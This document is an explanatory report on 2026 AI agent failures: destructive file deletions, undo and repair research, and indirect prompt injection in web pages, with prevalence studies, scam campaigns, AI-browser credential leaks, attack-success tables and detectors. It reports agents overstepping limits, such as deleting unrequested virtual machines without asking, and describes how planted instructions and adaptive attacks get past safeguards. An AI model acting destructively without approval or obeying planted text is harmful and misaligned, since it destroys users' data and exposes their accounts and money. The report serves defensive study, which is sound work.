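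A small mistake in a command can delete far more than the agent intended. In one report, an agent tried to delete a file named "~". On Mac and Linux, the program that runs typed commands treats an unquoted "~" as the user's home directory, which holds nearly all of that person's files. The agent didn't quote the character, so the command deleted the home directory.

In 2026, an agent running a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made a similar error. It wrongly expanded the variable that stands for the home directory and deleted the directory's contents, according to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026). An agent may also delete the wrong files when it empties a Windows junction, which looks like an ordinary folder but leads to a different one elsewhere on the disk. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes such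 a case from September 2026.

Other deletions happen because the agent makes a decision it should have left to the user. 李 (2026), in *大模型安全拉响警报*, recounts an example from OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 Sol. A user asked the model to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers) named 1, 2 and 3. It couldn't find them, so it deleted machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of them might be gone. OpenAI attributed such behaviour to the model being too eager to finish and tending to treat anything the user hadn't clearly forbidden as allowed.

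Lost instructions are harder to blame on the model. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long session the harness replaces earlier messages with a summary. If the summary omits "wait for my approval", even a perfectly obedient model can't follow that instruction. *Holding Agents Accountable* describes how an agent called OpenClaw deleted the emails of a safety director at Meta Superintelligence without approval. She thought summarising had removed her instruction to wait. Storing the approval rule in the harness, outside the conversation, would avoid this.

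Existing guardrails, such as approval prompts, command filters and restricted working areas, often fail because they don't show what a command will do to the files, or because they interrupt so much legitimate work that users turn them off.

### How often does it happen?

OpenAI confirmed in July that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files and described the deletions as rare, honest mistakes (Jucan, 2026, *OpenAI admite că noul său model mai șterge din greșeală fișierele utilizatorilor*). The company said they usually happened only when several conditions were met at once, including that the user had given the agent full access to the computer (鹭羽, 2026, *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac*).

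No task in APEX-Agents, the benchmark of office work described in the previous section, calls for a deletion, but Vidgen and colleagues found deletions in 36 of 30,720 runs, or 0.12%. GPT-5.2 accounted for 21 of those runs, Grok 4 for 6, Gemini 3 Flash for 5, and Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B for 2 each. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking had none.

Each model had 3,840 runs, so GPT-5.2 deleted something in about 0.55% of its runs, or one in 183. That risk is low for a single task but adds up for someone who delegates several tasks a day. A model with no deletions could still have a true rate of up to about 0.08%. The count might include harmless cases, such as an agent removing a temporary file it had made. It also omits overwriting, which was more common than deletion in the public reports. The models are about a year old.

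The wording of a request can make a large difference to whether an agent causes harm. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (February 2026), Jones, Zhang and colleagues started with requests for ordinary desktop tasks and searched for realistic, harmless versions that led agents to cause harm. The table shows the percentage of starting requests for which the search succeeded, using the higher result where they tried two versions of the search.

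| Agent | Operating-system tasks | Tasks across several applications |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.5 | 60.8 |
| Operator (OpenAI) | 81.6 | 67.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.0 | 86.7 |

These numbers don't estimate the risk in everyday use, because Jones and colleagues were looking for failures and made up to ten attempts per request. The harms include weakened security settings as well as lost data. An automatic judge produced the scores, and people who checked a sample of the harms it flagged confirmed 79.5% of them. But for Haiku and Operator, the table includes only tasks that had caused no harm in five runs with the original wording, so a small change to a safe request was often enough to cause harm.

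The problem affects more than one model. Jones and colleagues gave 117 confirmed requests to seven other agents, three times each. Depending on the agent, between 35.0% and 53.8% of the requests caused harm at least once. In one recurring pattern, a vague request to clean up led the agent to delete too much. Agents don't reliably choose the option that preserves data when users don't say what to keep.

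### Staging and snapshots

The safest time to undo a change is before it reaches the real files. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS for this purpose. It is a filesystem, the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files, and it sits between the agent and the user's existing disk. Suppose the agent runs a script to tidy a folder, and the script also deletes two documents:

1. YoloFS intercepts every change the script makes and holds it in a separate staging area. Both documents stay on the real disk.
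2. The agent's view of the folder includes the staged changes, so the documents appear to be gone. YoloFS does this with a table that points each changed file name to a new copy, to an existing file on the disk, or to nothing. To delete a file, it points the name to nothing. To rename one, it points the new name to the old contents, without copying them.
3. When the script ends, YoloFS takes a snapshot of the staged state and gives the agent a list of the files that the script created, changed or deleted.
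4. If the agent recognises a mistake, it can return to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the agent can reverse this step too.
5. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes and either commits them to the real disk or discards them. The agent can't commit its own changes.

Zhong and colleagues tested this with 11 tasks in which a routine command, such as one that formats code, did hidden damage. With YoloFS, Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of the 11 tasks. Without YoloFS, it let the damage happen in 10 and asked the user about the other. It had no instruction to look for destructive changes in either setup.

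In one of the 8 successes, the formatting command rewrote two source files and deleted two documents. The agent noticed this in the list, restored the previous snapshot and read the script to find out why. In the 3 failures, the agent saw the changes but considered them normal. One script copied a program's source code to another folder and deleted the original, and the agent took this to be part of the procedure. The real files were still safe, but only the user's review would have prevented their loss.

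The same model did much better with a list of what had changed, which suggests that agents often carry on unaware because the harness doesn't show them the changes. The test was small, though, and the projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code. Zhong and colleagues kept them short to make unexpected effects easier to spot. In a folder with thousands of files, both the agent and the user could miss two deletions in a long list.

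Staging didn't make ordinary work harder. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, and needed the user's attention 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9. But YoloFS runs only on Linux, so it wouldn't have helped the Windows and Mac users in the cases above.

### What undo cannot reverse

Most research on agents doesn't provide a way to undo their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. It distinguishes between correcting the agent's own memory, reversing a half-finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment or a deletion, and finds that the last is the rarest.

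In *Can You Undo It?* (November 2026), Waghmare and Sufi set out three conditions for restoring something exactly. There must be a full record of the earlier state. Whoever undoes the change must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change.

Two cases in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) show how these conditions can fail. Google's Antigravity agent was clearing one project's temporary files when it deleted a whole drive partition. Its command bypassed the recycle bin, so there was no record to restore from. In the other case, an agent exploring a booking system removed another member from a waiting list and could not put that person back. A browsing agent can easily end up in this position, because the website's owner controls the records.

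Leaks don't meet the third condition. If an agent sends the wrong document to a client, deleting the message doesn't erase what the client has already read. Staging can't help here, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent reads files in protected locations.

A backup can undo the damage only if it covers the lost files and the agent hasn't deleted it too. 鹭羽 describes a developer who lost an entire production database to GPT-5.6 but had backed it up manually an hour earlier. Programmers often rely on Git, which keeps a history of a project's files. But Git tracks only the files the user has selected, and it normally stores the history in a folder inside the project, where the agent can delete it.

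Restoring a backup can also destroy work. If an agent damages a shared report at 10:00 and a colleague adds a paragraph at 11:00, restoring the 9:00 version removes the colleague's paragraph. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests on small text files, restoring the whole file lost the later work every time. They also tested merging, in which software compared the original, the agent's version and the current version, then removed only the agent's changes. This worked when the agent and the colleague had changed separate paragraphs. When both had edited the same passage, the software left the decision to a person.

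Text typed into a web form can also be lost before it is submitted. Waghmare and Sufi found that after a tab closes, the same browser may restore text from a plain box but lose it from a rich text editor. An agent that closes a tab to recover from an error may therefore erase a long draft that no server has stored.

### Repairing the damage

When an action can't be exactly undone, the agent may still be able to limit the harm. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced BackBench, a set of 50 tasks that begin after something has gone wrong. The harms fall into five categories: loss of access, financial harm, lost or corrupted data, deliberate misuse and security breaches. The agent gets either 15 or 50 steps to repair the harm.

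In one task, the agent had posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a public chat channel instead of the accounting team's private one. In a good recovery, it deleted the message, checked that only the accounting team still had access, shared the file in the right channel and told the people concerned. Anyone who had already read the spreadsheet still had the information.

Li and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own with two versions that drafted ten recovery plans and chose one before acting. In the first version, another model chose the plan using a list of qualities that people had said they valued, such as speed and avoiding new harm. In the second, a small model trained on 1,130 human comparisons of plans chose it. People then compared complete recovery attempts in pairs. On a scale like the one used for chess ratings, the first version scored 75 points higher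 than Sonnet alone and the second 120 points higher. Li and colleagues estimate that people would prefer the first version to Sonnet alone 61% of the time and the second 67%.

These scores measure which attempt people preferred, not how many of the 50 harms an agent fully repaired. When two people judged the same pair of recovery plans, their agreement was only slightly better than chance (0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

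A larger limitation is that BackBench tells the agent that harm has occurred. In most of the public reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent didn't realise it had done any harm, so it would never have started a repair. An agent's repair can also make things worse. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that, while trying to undo an error, mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it.

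### Comparing the disk before and after

The before-and-after snapshots that Vidgen and colleagues use for grading can also detect damage that the agent hasn't noticed. Before the run, a program records the path and hash of every file. Afterwards it does the same again and compares the two lists:

| Before | After | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The file is there | The path is empty and no other file has the same hash | The agent deleted it |
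| The file is there | The path is empty, but a new path has the same hash | The agent moved or renamed it |
| The file is there | The path is the same but the hash is different | The agent edited or overwrote it |
| The path is empty | A file is there | The agent created it |

The program then sets aside the changes that the task required. Any other change breaks an invariant and needs an explanation. For Cowork's legal documents, checking only the file names would have found 110 apparently successful copies. Comparing hashes would have revealed that none of them matched the real contents, provided the program had recorded the full documents rather than just the placeholders.

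The comparison has to cover more than the agent's assigned folder, because 42% of the harm in Zhong and colleagues' study fell outside the project. But covering more of the disk also picks up more changes the agent didn't make, since other programs write logs and save settings all the time. Running the test on a separate virtual machine with nothing else open removes most of this noise. A second run without the agent can show which of the remaining changes happen anyway.

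Comparing snapshots from before and after a run can't reveal a file that the agent deleted and then restored in between. A list of hashes can show that a file is missing, but to restore it, the test or the user's computer needs a copy of the contents, stored where the agent can't reach it.

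## How do instructions hidden in a page reach the agent?

Some failures begin when another person plants hidden instructions in what the agent reads. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker has no direct contact with the agent and instead leaves the text where the agent will come across it while working for someone else. People can sometimes see these "hidden" instructions.

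### Why a model can mistake page text for a command

Suppose the railway's site shows passenger reviews, and one contains an instruction for any AI agent to buy the ticket from a different site. When the agent captures the page, the review reaches the model in the same input as the developer's instructions and the user's request. The harness can label each part, but the labels are also text, and nothing forces the model to treat the page as information rather than instructions. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) traces the weakness to this lack of a reliable boundary between instructions and data. Greshake and colleagues first described the problem in *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023).

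A model needs some of the instructions on a page, such as which order to write a date in and when to press Apply on a form, so it can't protect itself by ignoring them all. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts button labels, navigation elements and help text among the legitimate instructions on ordinary pages.

Some sites address AI agents for good reasons. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, mentions software documentation with a request that AI readers open an index file first. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, uses a notice in its report *Fooling AI Agents* to ask agents to treat the examples of attacks as educational. An instruction addressed to AI agents therefore isn't necessarily hostile, and the model has to judge whether it serves the user.

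### Where planted text turns up

Anyone who can add text to a page can plant an instruction there. The site's owner controls the whole page, including code that visitors don't see. Visitors may be able to post comments, reviews or job advertisements. If the agent also opens the user's email and shared documents, anyone who can email the user or edit one of those documents can plant instructions too.

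Chen and colleagues collected planted text from pages that a browser agent in public use had read between September 2025 and September 2026. They added examples from an earlier benchmark, for a total of 38,675 examples. Several of the researchers work at Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser.

| Place | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paragraph on a page | 11,105 | 28.7% |
| Comments, reviews and other users' posts | 9,960 | 25.8% |
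| Shared document | 8,432 | 21.8% |
| Email or other message | 3,654 | 9.4% |
| Page code, undisplayed text and image descriptions | 3,254 | 8.4% |
| Code-hosting site | 1,650 | 4.3% |
| Elsewhere, such as footers and tables | 620 | 1.6% |

These shares probably overstate how often the text is visible. Chen and colleagues kept an example only if the text was still present in four versions of the page, including a screenshot, and they moved some of the text to meet this requirement.

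Khodayari and colleagues found that most planted text on the open web was invisible to people. Of their 15,387 examples, 51% were in response headers, the information that a server sends ahead of a page. Most of the rest were in page code or in text that the browser doesn't display. When the researchers reloaded the pages in January 2026, they could confirm in only 236 cases that a visitor would see the text.

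The headers should matter little to a browsing agent, because they aren't part of the DOM or the picture on the screen. They are more likely to reach crawlers, which collect pages in bulk and may keep the server's whole response. Emails and shared documents make up 31% of Chen and colleagues' examples but rarely appear in a public archive, because they usually require a login. So a count of hidden instructions on the open web includes many that a browsing agent would never receive and leaves out many that would reach it through emails and shared documents.

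### How conversion changes what arrives

Planted text reaches the model only if it survives the harness's conversion of the page. The table shows what usually happens, although tools differ.

| Place of the text | Full HTML | Plain text | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible comment or review | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept, if in view |
| Text the browser doesn't display | Kept | Often kept | Sometimes kept | Lost |
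| Developer's comment in the code | Kept | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Written description of an image | Kept | Often lost | Kept | Lost |
| Words inside a picture | Lost | Lost | Lost | Kept, if in view |

Two agents on the same page can therefore face different risks. An agent that sees only screenshots doesn't receive an instruction hidden in the page's code, but it does receive one shown in an advert's image. An agent that reads only text would miss the instruction in the image.

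In September 2026, Saxton tested this on a small scale by publishing a fake council page about bin collections with six planted instructions. His text-extraction tool dropped two of them, one in a code comment and one in an image's description. The other four reached the model as ordinary text, with nothing to distinguish them from the collection days, though none of his agents obeyed them. A person looking at the page would have seen only a £52 charge, while the model also received a request to tell the user that the service was free.

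Converting a page to plain text can also make planted text look more trustworthy, because it removes the HTML clues that a passage is a code comment or that the browser doesn't display it. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different planted instructions, using four versions of each page. The models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs with plain text, 1.1% with HTML, 1.1% with a structured snapshot from Playwright, and 0.2% with the server's raw response.

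Khodayari and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the missing clues. But 20.3% of the HTML runs and 25.8% of the raw-response runs ended in errors, mostly because the pages were too long for some models, so the low rates for those versions are hard to interpret. The snapshot is a better comparison because only 3.5% of its runs ended in errors, but it may have left out some of the planted text, which would lower the rate for a different reason. The test also involved a single summary of each page, so it doesn't show how often a browsing agent would take a harmful action.

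### How much of the open web carries it

Hidden instructions are rare on the public web. In a study published in April 2026, Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion pages on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). The pages came from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. A program looked for 3,963 phrases typical of hidden instructions. The researchers then reviewed the matches and rejected more than half, such as tutorials about such instructions.

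That left 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The pages belonged to only 285 hosts, whose operators had planted 80.6% of the instructions. Advertisers, sellers and others who post on a platform had planted 17.6%, and the other 1.8% were in ordinary comments.

To study what the instructions were for, Khodayari and colleagues added 3,312 more from two services that scan internet-connected servers. The next table covers all 15,387, some of which have more than one aim.

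| Aim | Instructions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 58% |
| Stop AI systems from reusing text or personal details | 4,093 | 27% |
| Expose a visitor as an AI | 3,096 | 20% |
| Replace the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promote a product, site or person | 1,521 | 10% |
| Obtain secrets | 13 | 0.1% |

About 10% of the text was therefore commercial or self-promoting. The researchers didn't count harmless text separately, but little of the text was plainly dangerous. Attempts to obtain secrets or make the system run commands numbered at most 170, or about 1%.

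Khodayari and colleagues classify disruptive instructions as offensive, which may make the web look more hostile than it is. By their count, at least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts carried both disruptive and protective instructions. Many of the owners of these hosts were probably targeting crawlers to keep their pages out of AI systems.

The instructions meant to expose an AI are more relevant to form-filling agents. Most tell any AI reader to include a particular sign in its answer, and they appear in places such as forums, sign-up pages and job applications. An agent that complied while applying for a job on the user's behalf could get the application rejected, even though whoever planted the text wasn't trying to steal from anyone.

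Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already had a hidden instruction in that copy. Hidden instructions were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites and on banking and air-travel sites, and more common on job, shopping and web-hosting sites.

The figure of one page in 124,000 is a minimum because the search could miss unfamiliar wording, other languages, words inside pictures and anything behind a login. It would also miss a site that shows planted text only to AI agents.

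Google searched the same archive and reported a similar mixture in April 2026. It found pranks, requests to add context to AI summaries, search promotion, attempts to keep agents away, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. Most of the malicious ones looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the number of cases, so the increase could be only a few pages.

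### What agents meet in use

The text that Chen and colleagues collected looks more hostile. They class 43% of it as seeking an unauthorised action, 34% as disrupting the task and 18% as trying to extract data. The examples from the earlier benchmark account for only part of the 43%. Even if all 6,488 of them sought an unauthorised action, at least 10,219 of the 32,187 examples from live sites (32%) did too.

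Part of the difference comes from where the two groups looked, since agents in use also open messages and documents. The groups also selected their material differently. Chen and colleagues started with pages that the browser agent's own safety software had flagged, plus a sample of pages that matched suspicious patterns. Language models then classified 5.3% of these pages as containing a real attempt to redirect an agent. Because the pages were already under suspicion, the figure doesn't measure how often a user's agent meets an attack. Some of the pages may also have been tests, since people send browser agents to pages like these to check whether the agents are vulnerable.

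### Scams, misleading pages and plain errors

A page can lead an agent astray without giving it any instructions. On the railway's site, the possibilities might look like this:

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | A review asks AI agents to buy the ticket elsewhere |
| Phishing | A copy of the railway's site asks for the user's card number |
| Misleading design | The booking includes insurance unless the user unticks a box |
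| Wrong content | The timetable lists a train that no longer runs |

A hidden instruction works when the model treats text on the page as a command. Timing errors, misread forms and mishandled files can happen even when the model is following the user's request, because it acts on wrong information or misses something, as a person might.

Real scams often combine these methods. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that the security company found on live websites in July 2026. In the first, a site posing as software documentation contained text planted to make an agent buy a $3 licence, and offered human visitors the same fake product. In Zscaler's sandbox, agents running 4 of the 26 models tested made the payment.

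The second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and its planted text presented it to AI systems as the official site. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when the test also supplied the genuine site. Without the genuine site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone. Every test included the planted text, so it isn't clear whether the two models obeyed an instruction or were fooled by a convincing copy. Testing the same page without the planted text would distinguish between these explanations.

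In March 2026, Unit 42 described other live pages designed to make agents donate money, send $5,000 to a stranger, delete a database or buy running shoes. Zscaler later linked the running-shoe site to the licence scam it had described, which suggests that the same people were behind both. Another page, advertising "military glasses", contained 24 attempts to get a scam past an AI system that reviews adverts. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attempt working on an ad-review system in real use. These pages show that criminals are trying the method, but they are weak evidence that it has made them money.

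### Flaws in AI browsers

An attack can do more damage when the agent works inside the user's own browser, where the user may be signed in to email, a bank and a password manager. Browsers normally enforce the same-origin policy, a rule that stops a page on one site from reading the contents of another. But the policy doesn't stop a person, or an agent with similar access, from copying an account number from one tab to another.

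*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, a University of Washington paper from April 2026, compares seven browsers with built-in agents and finds that their agents have very different levels of access. In the least restrictive browsers, a malicious page that redirects the agent can use it to bypass the same-origin policy and steal content from other sites. Kohlbrenner, one of the researchers, told the University of Washington that these are to some extent the attacks people already face, adapted for machines, but that agents fall for some that wouldn't fool a person.

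Security researchers have demonstrated such attacks on publicly available products. In August 2025, researchers publicised one against Comet. *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, written by one of the people who found it, says that several more disclosures followed. The security company Zenity later found that planted text could make Comet take over a password manager if the user was already signed in. The agent could then change settings or extract passwords while the user saw only harmless replies. According to CyberScoop, Zenity reported its findings to Perplexity in 2025, and a fix came in February 2026.

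In June 2026, the security company LayerX showed that web content could make AI browsers, including ChatGPT Atlas and Comet, leak login details (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*). All six products LayerX tested leaked data, and most of their makers had not fixed the problem by 30 June (Horne, 2026, *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*).

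## How often do agents obey hidden instructions, and what reduces the risk?

In tests that developers published in 2026, hidden instructions rarely redirected the newest browser agents, especially when the product's safeguards were on. But the same model can fail 0% of the time in one test and more than 90% of the time in another. The result depends on how skilled the attackers are, how many attempts they get and what counts as a successful attack.

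### Rates for browser agents

The most detailed figures come from the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report that Anthropic published with the model in September 2026. Its browser test has 110 scenarios in which an agent encounters a planted instruction while working for a user. Professional testers developed the attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then used them on newer models, with ten attempts per scenario. A program checked whether each attack succeeded. Anthropic chose scenarios in which the agent always encounters the attack, so an agent couldn't score well by failing to reach it.

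The agents ran in Claude Cowork, once without safeguards and once in auto mode. Auto mode uses probes to check incoming content for planted instructions and a classifier that can block dangerous actions.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success, no safeguards | Attempts that succeeded, auto mode | Scenarios with a success, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
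| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% | 1 of 110 |

The agents with zero failures may still be vulnerable. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, an agent that fell for 2.7% of attacks could plausibly get through all 110 without a failure. An attacker who practised on Fable 5.1 instead of Opus 4.7 might also do better. Cowork always runs the probes, so the rates without safeguards don't describe a real product.

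Most of the successful attacks counted against Fable 5.1 succeeded against an older model. When a classifier for cyber or biological risks blocks a request, an older model answers it instead. About 11% of the attempts fell back to Claude Opus 4.8 in this way, and they account for 20 of the 29 successful attacks. By a rough calculation, one in six of these attempts succeeded, compared with fewer than 1% of those that stayed with Fable 5.1, so the fallback made hidden instructions more likely to work.

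Browser agents were far more vulnerable earlier in the year. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's figures, reports that without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 80.41% of scenarios against Claude Opus 4.6, 55.41% against Sonnet 4.6 and 0.68% against Mythos Preview. Safeguards cut these rates to 7.43%, 4.05% and zero. The percentages are consistent with a test of 148 scenarios.

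According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% for robustness against indirect injection, which would leave a failure rate of 2.87%. OpenAI and Anthropic use different tests, so we can't tell from this figure which company's browser agent is safer.

The security company Gray Swan tests models from several developers in 37 scenarios covering coding, tool use and desktop programs, using 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models. Anthropic reports that an attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts was 1.0% against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company. For most other models, it was between 24% and 53%. The Claude models ran without their special protections against injection, but older models handled some of their requests.

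These scores also go out of date quickly. In July, according to the news site The Decoder, Opus 5 scored 2.0% on Gray Swan's test after 15 attempts. In September it scored 4.8%, after Anthropic's report added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Anthropic had also changed how the test handled blocked requests, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

### From one attempt to many

A low success rate per attempt can become a high one for an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt has the same chance $p$ of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

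$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

When $p$ is 1%, this gives about 10% after 10 attempts and 63% after 100.

Real attempts vary in their chance of success and are not independent. For Fable 5.1 without safeguards, $p$ is 2.64%, so the formula predicts at least one success in 23% of scenarios after ten attempts. The actual figure was 9%, because all 29 successes occurred in 10 of the 110 scenarios.

A longer test of Opus 4.6 on desktop tasks shows the same pattern. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's February card, reports that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. At that rate, the formula predicts near-certain success long before the 200th attempt. But the measured figure after 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards, evidently because some attacks never work however often someone repeats them.

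Anthropic calls 200 attempts a deliberately permissive test, because real attackers usually don't know the exact setup and risk detection with each attempt. But an attacker can also target many people at once. In Anthropic's example, one email sent to a thousand inboxes could affect every agent that summarises it. If those agents run the same model with the same safeguards, their results aren't independent, and the email may work on most of them or on hardly any.

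### What training the model achieves

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions that don't come from the user. The drop from 80.41% for Opus 4.6 to 0.68% for Mythos Preview happened without safeguards, so it must come mainly from the model itself. Training protects against attacks aimed at the agent's answer as well as its actions, and the user doesn't have to approve anything.

However, a model that resists attacks in one setting may not resist them in another. Sonnet 5 was the most resistant to attacks of the four models in the browser test, but on 14 desktop tasks, attacks succeeded in 2.25% of attempts against it and only 0.07% against Fable 5.1. Letting the model reason before it acts often helps too, though it takes longer. On the same desktop tasks, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.18% of attempts with reasoning and 3.57% without it.

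A stronger attacker can also turn a low attack success rate into a high one. Gray Swan tested Opus 5 on 40 coding scenarios with an attack program that it had trained on those same scenarios, and 2.68% of attempts succeeded. After Gray Swan trained a new version for longer and on more varied attacks, 90.93% succeeded. Adding probes reduced this to 18.21%, but at least one of the 200 attempts still succeeded in every scenario. These rates don't carry over to browser agents, which have different tools, but a similar jump could happen in a browser test.

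### Screening pages before the model acts

A developer can also use a detector to check pages for planted instructions before the agent reads them. This protects the agent only if the detector catches most attacks without rejecting too many ordinary pages. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues published BrowseSafe++ to measure both. Its 38,675 planted instructions come mostly from live websites. Each one appears on an attack page paired with a control page that is identical except for the planted text, which is removed.

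The matched controls have the same topic, style and help text as the attack pages, so a detector can tell them apart only by the planted instruction. Without this matching, if most attack pages were shops and most clean pages were news articles, a detector could score well by recognising shops.

Every page comes as HTML, Markdown (plain text with simple formatting marks), an accessibility tree and a screenshot. The pages cover twelve types of website. In 24.4% of pairs, the planted instruction and the page share no language, usually because the instruction is in English and the page is not.

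Chen and colleagues trained a small text detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on 29,500 of the pairs. In training, they penalised it for misclassifying a page and also for failing to score the attack page higher than its control by a set margin. They then tested it on the other 9,175 pairs, along with general-purpose models that they simply asked to look for attacks. A hit is an attack page that the detector flags, and a false alarm is a control page that it flags. (The hit rates follow from the published accuracy and false-alarm rates, since half the test pages contain an attack.)

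| Detector | HTML: hits | HTML: false alarms | Accessibility tree: hits | Accessibility tree: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.0% | 1.4% | 91.9% | 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.5% | 14.3% | 96.1% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.6% | 21.0% | 96.8% | 19.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.9% | 25.3% | 99.2% | 27.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1% | 4.0% | 77.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.8% | 66.9% | 97.5% | 71.1% |

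Haiku catches nearly every attack by flagging most pages, while Opus 5.5 rarely raises a false alarm but misses about a fifth of the attacks. BrowseSafe-Guard does better overall and costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $18.95 to $180.61 for the frontier models. A second version, which works from screenshots, caught 92.8% of attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 6.1%.

BrowseSafe-Guard had an advantage because it was trained on pages from the same collection. Every detector's hit rate may also be too high, because Chen and colleagues kept a page only if at least four of six votes by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash identified an attack. This excluded instructions too subtle for those models to detect.

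Even with a 1.4% false-alarm rate, a browser that blocked every flagged page would mostly block harmless ones. Khodayari and colleagues found a planted instruction on about one public web page in 124,000, which would mean roughly 1,700 false alarms for every real attack. The true number would probably be lower, because the control pages are based on pages that had already looked suspicious, and ordinary pages should be easier to clear. An agent that reads email would also encounter more attacks.

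Detection rates also depend on the form in which the detector receives the page. Converting HTML to Markdown lowered them by about 4 percentage points for attacks that openly tell the agent to ignore its earlier instructions, and by 14 to 16 points for some less obvious attacks. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open-weight model, caught 73.7% of attacks when it used its best single text form, and 87.7% when a flag on any of the three forms counted as a detection. Checking all three takes more processing, though, and gives a detector more chances to raise a false alarm.

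A model can still obey an attack that it is able to recognise. Chen and colleagues had 15 models attempt the user's task on attack pages, and a model judge decided whether they had followed the planted instruction. In 74.15% of the cases where a model followed the instruction, it had flagged the same instruction as an attack in the separate detection test. Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the instruction on 19.74% of pages, compared with 1.97% for GPT-5.5. A separate detector that can stop the agent may therefore help even when the agent's own model could recognise the attack.

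### When the attacker adapts

A fixed set of attacks shows how an agent handles text that people have already planted, but a determined attacker can find out why an attempt failed and try again. To measure this risk, Chen and colleagues ran 1,024 tasks against seven agents, with up to 64 attempts per task. The first attempt used the original planted text, and a program revised it after each failure. An attack succeeded if its goal, fixed in advance, appeared in the agent's answer or in the resulting state of the test environment.

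For five of the seven agents, the table gives the percentage of tasks on which the attack succeeded. The last two columns split the adapted results by whether the attacker wanted only to influence the answer or to change something, such as a file or message.

| Agent's model | Original text | Adapted text | Adapted, answer only | Adapted, change of state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1 | 30.7 | 40.6 | 7.9 |
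| GPT-5.5 | 0.5 | 65.2 | 81.4 | 28.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6 | 78.8 | 86.0 | 59.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9 | 92.9 | 96.9 | 83.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6 | 95.4 | 97.0 | 91.4 |

GPT-5.5 had the best score on the original attacks, but it was more than twice as vulnerable as Sonnet 5 once the attacker adapted. Repeated attempts alone don't explain the increase. At the initial 0.5% success rate, 64 independent attempts would have succeeded on about 27% of tasks, not 65%.

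The adapted rates apply to an attacker who gets feedback on every attempt. A stranger planting text for someone else's agent wouldn't normally get that feedback, but could practise on their own copy of the same product. The risk from a skilled attacker probably lies between the two columns.

Sonnet 5's results also show how much the definition of success matters. The original attacks achieved their goals on 2.1% of these tasks, but in the other test the model judge found that Sonnet 5 followed the planted instruction on at least 19.74% of pages. The tasks and setups differed, but a judge may also count a partly obeyed instruction that would not meet a fixed goal.

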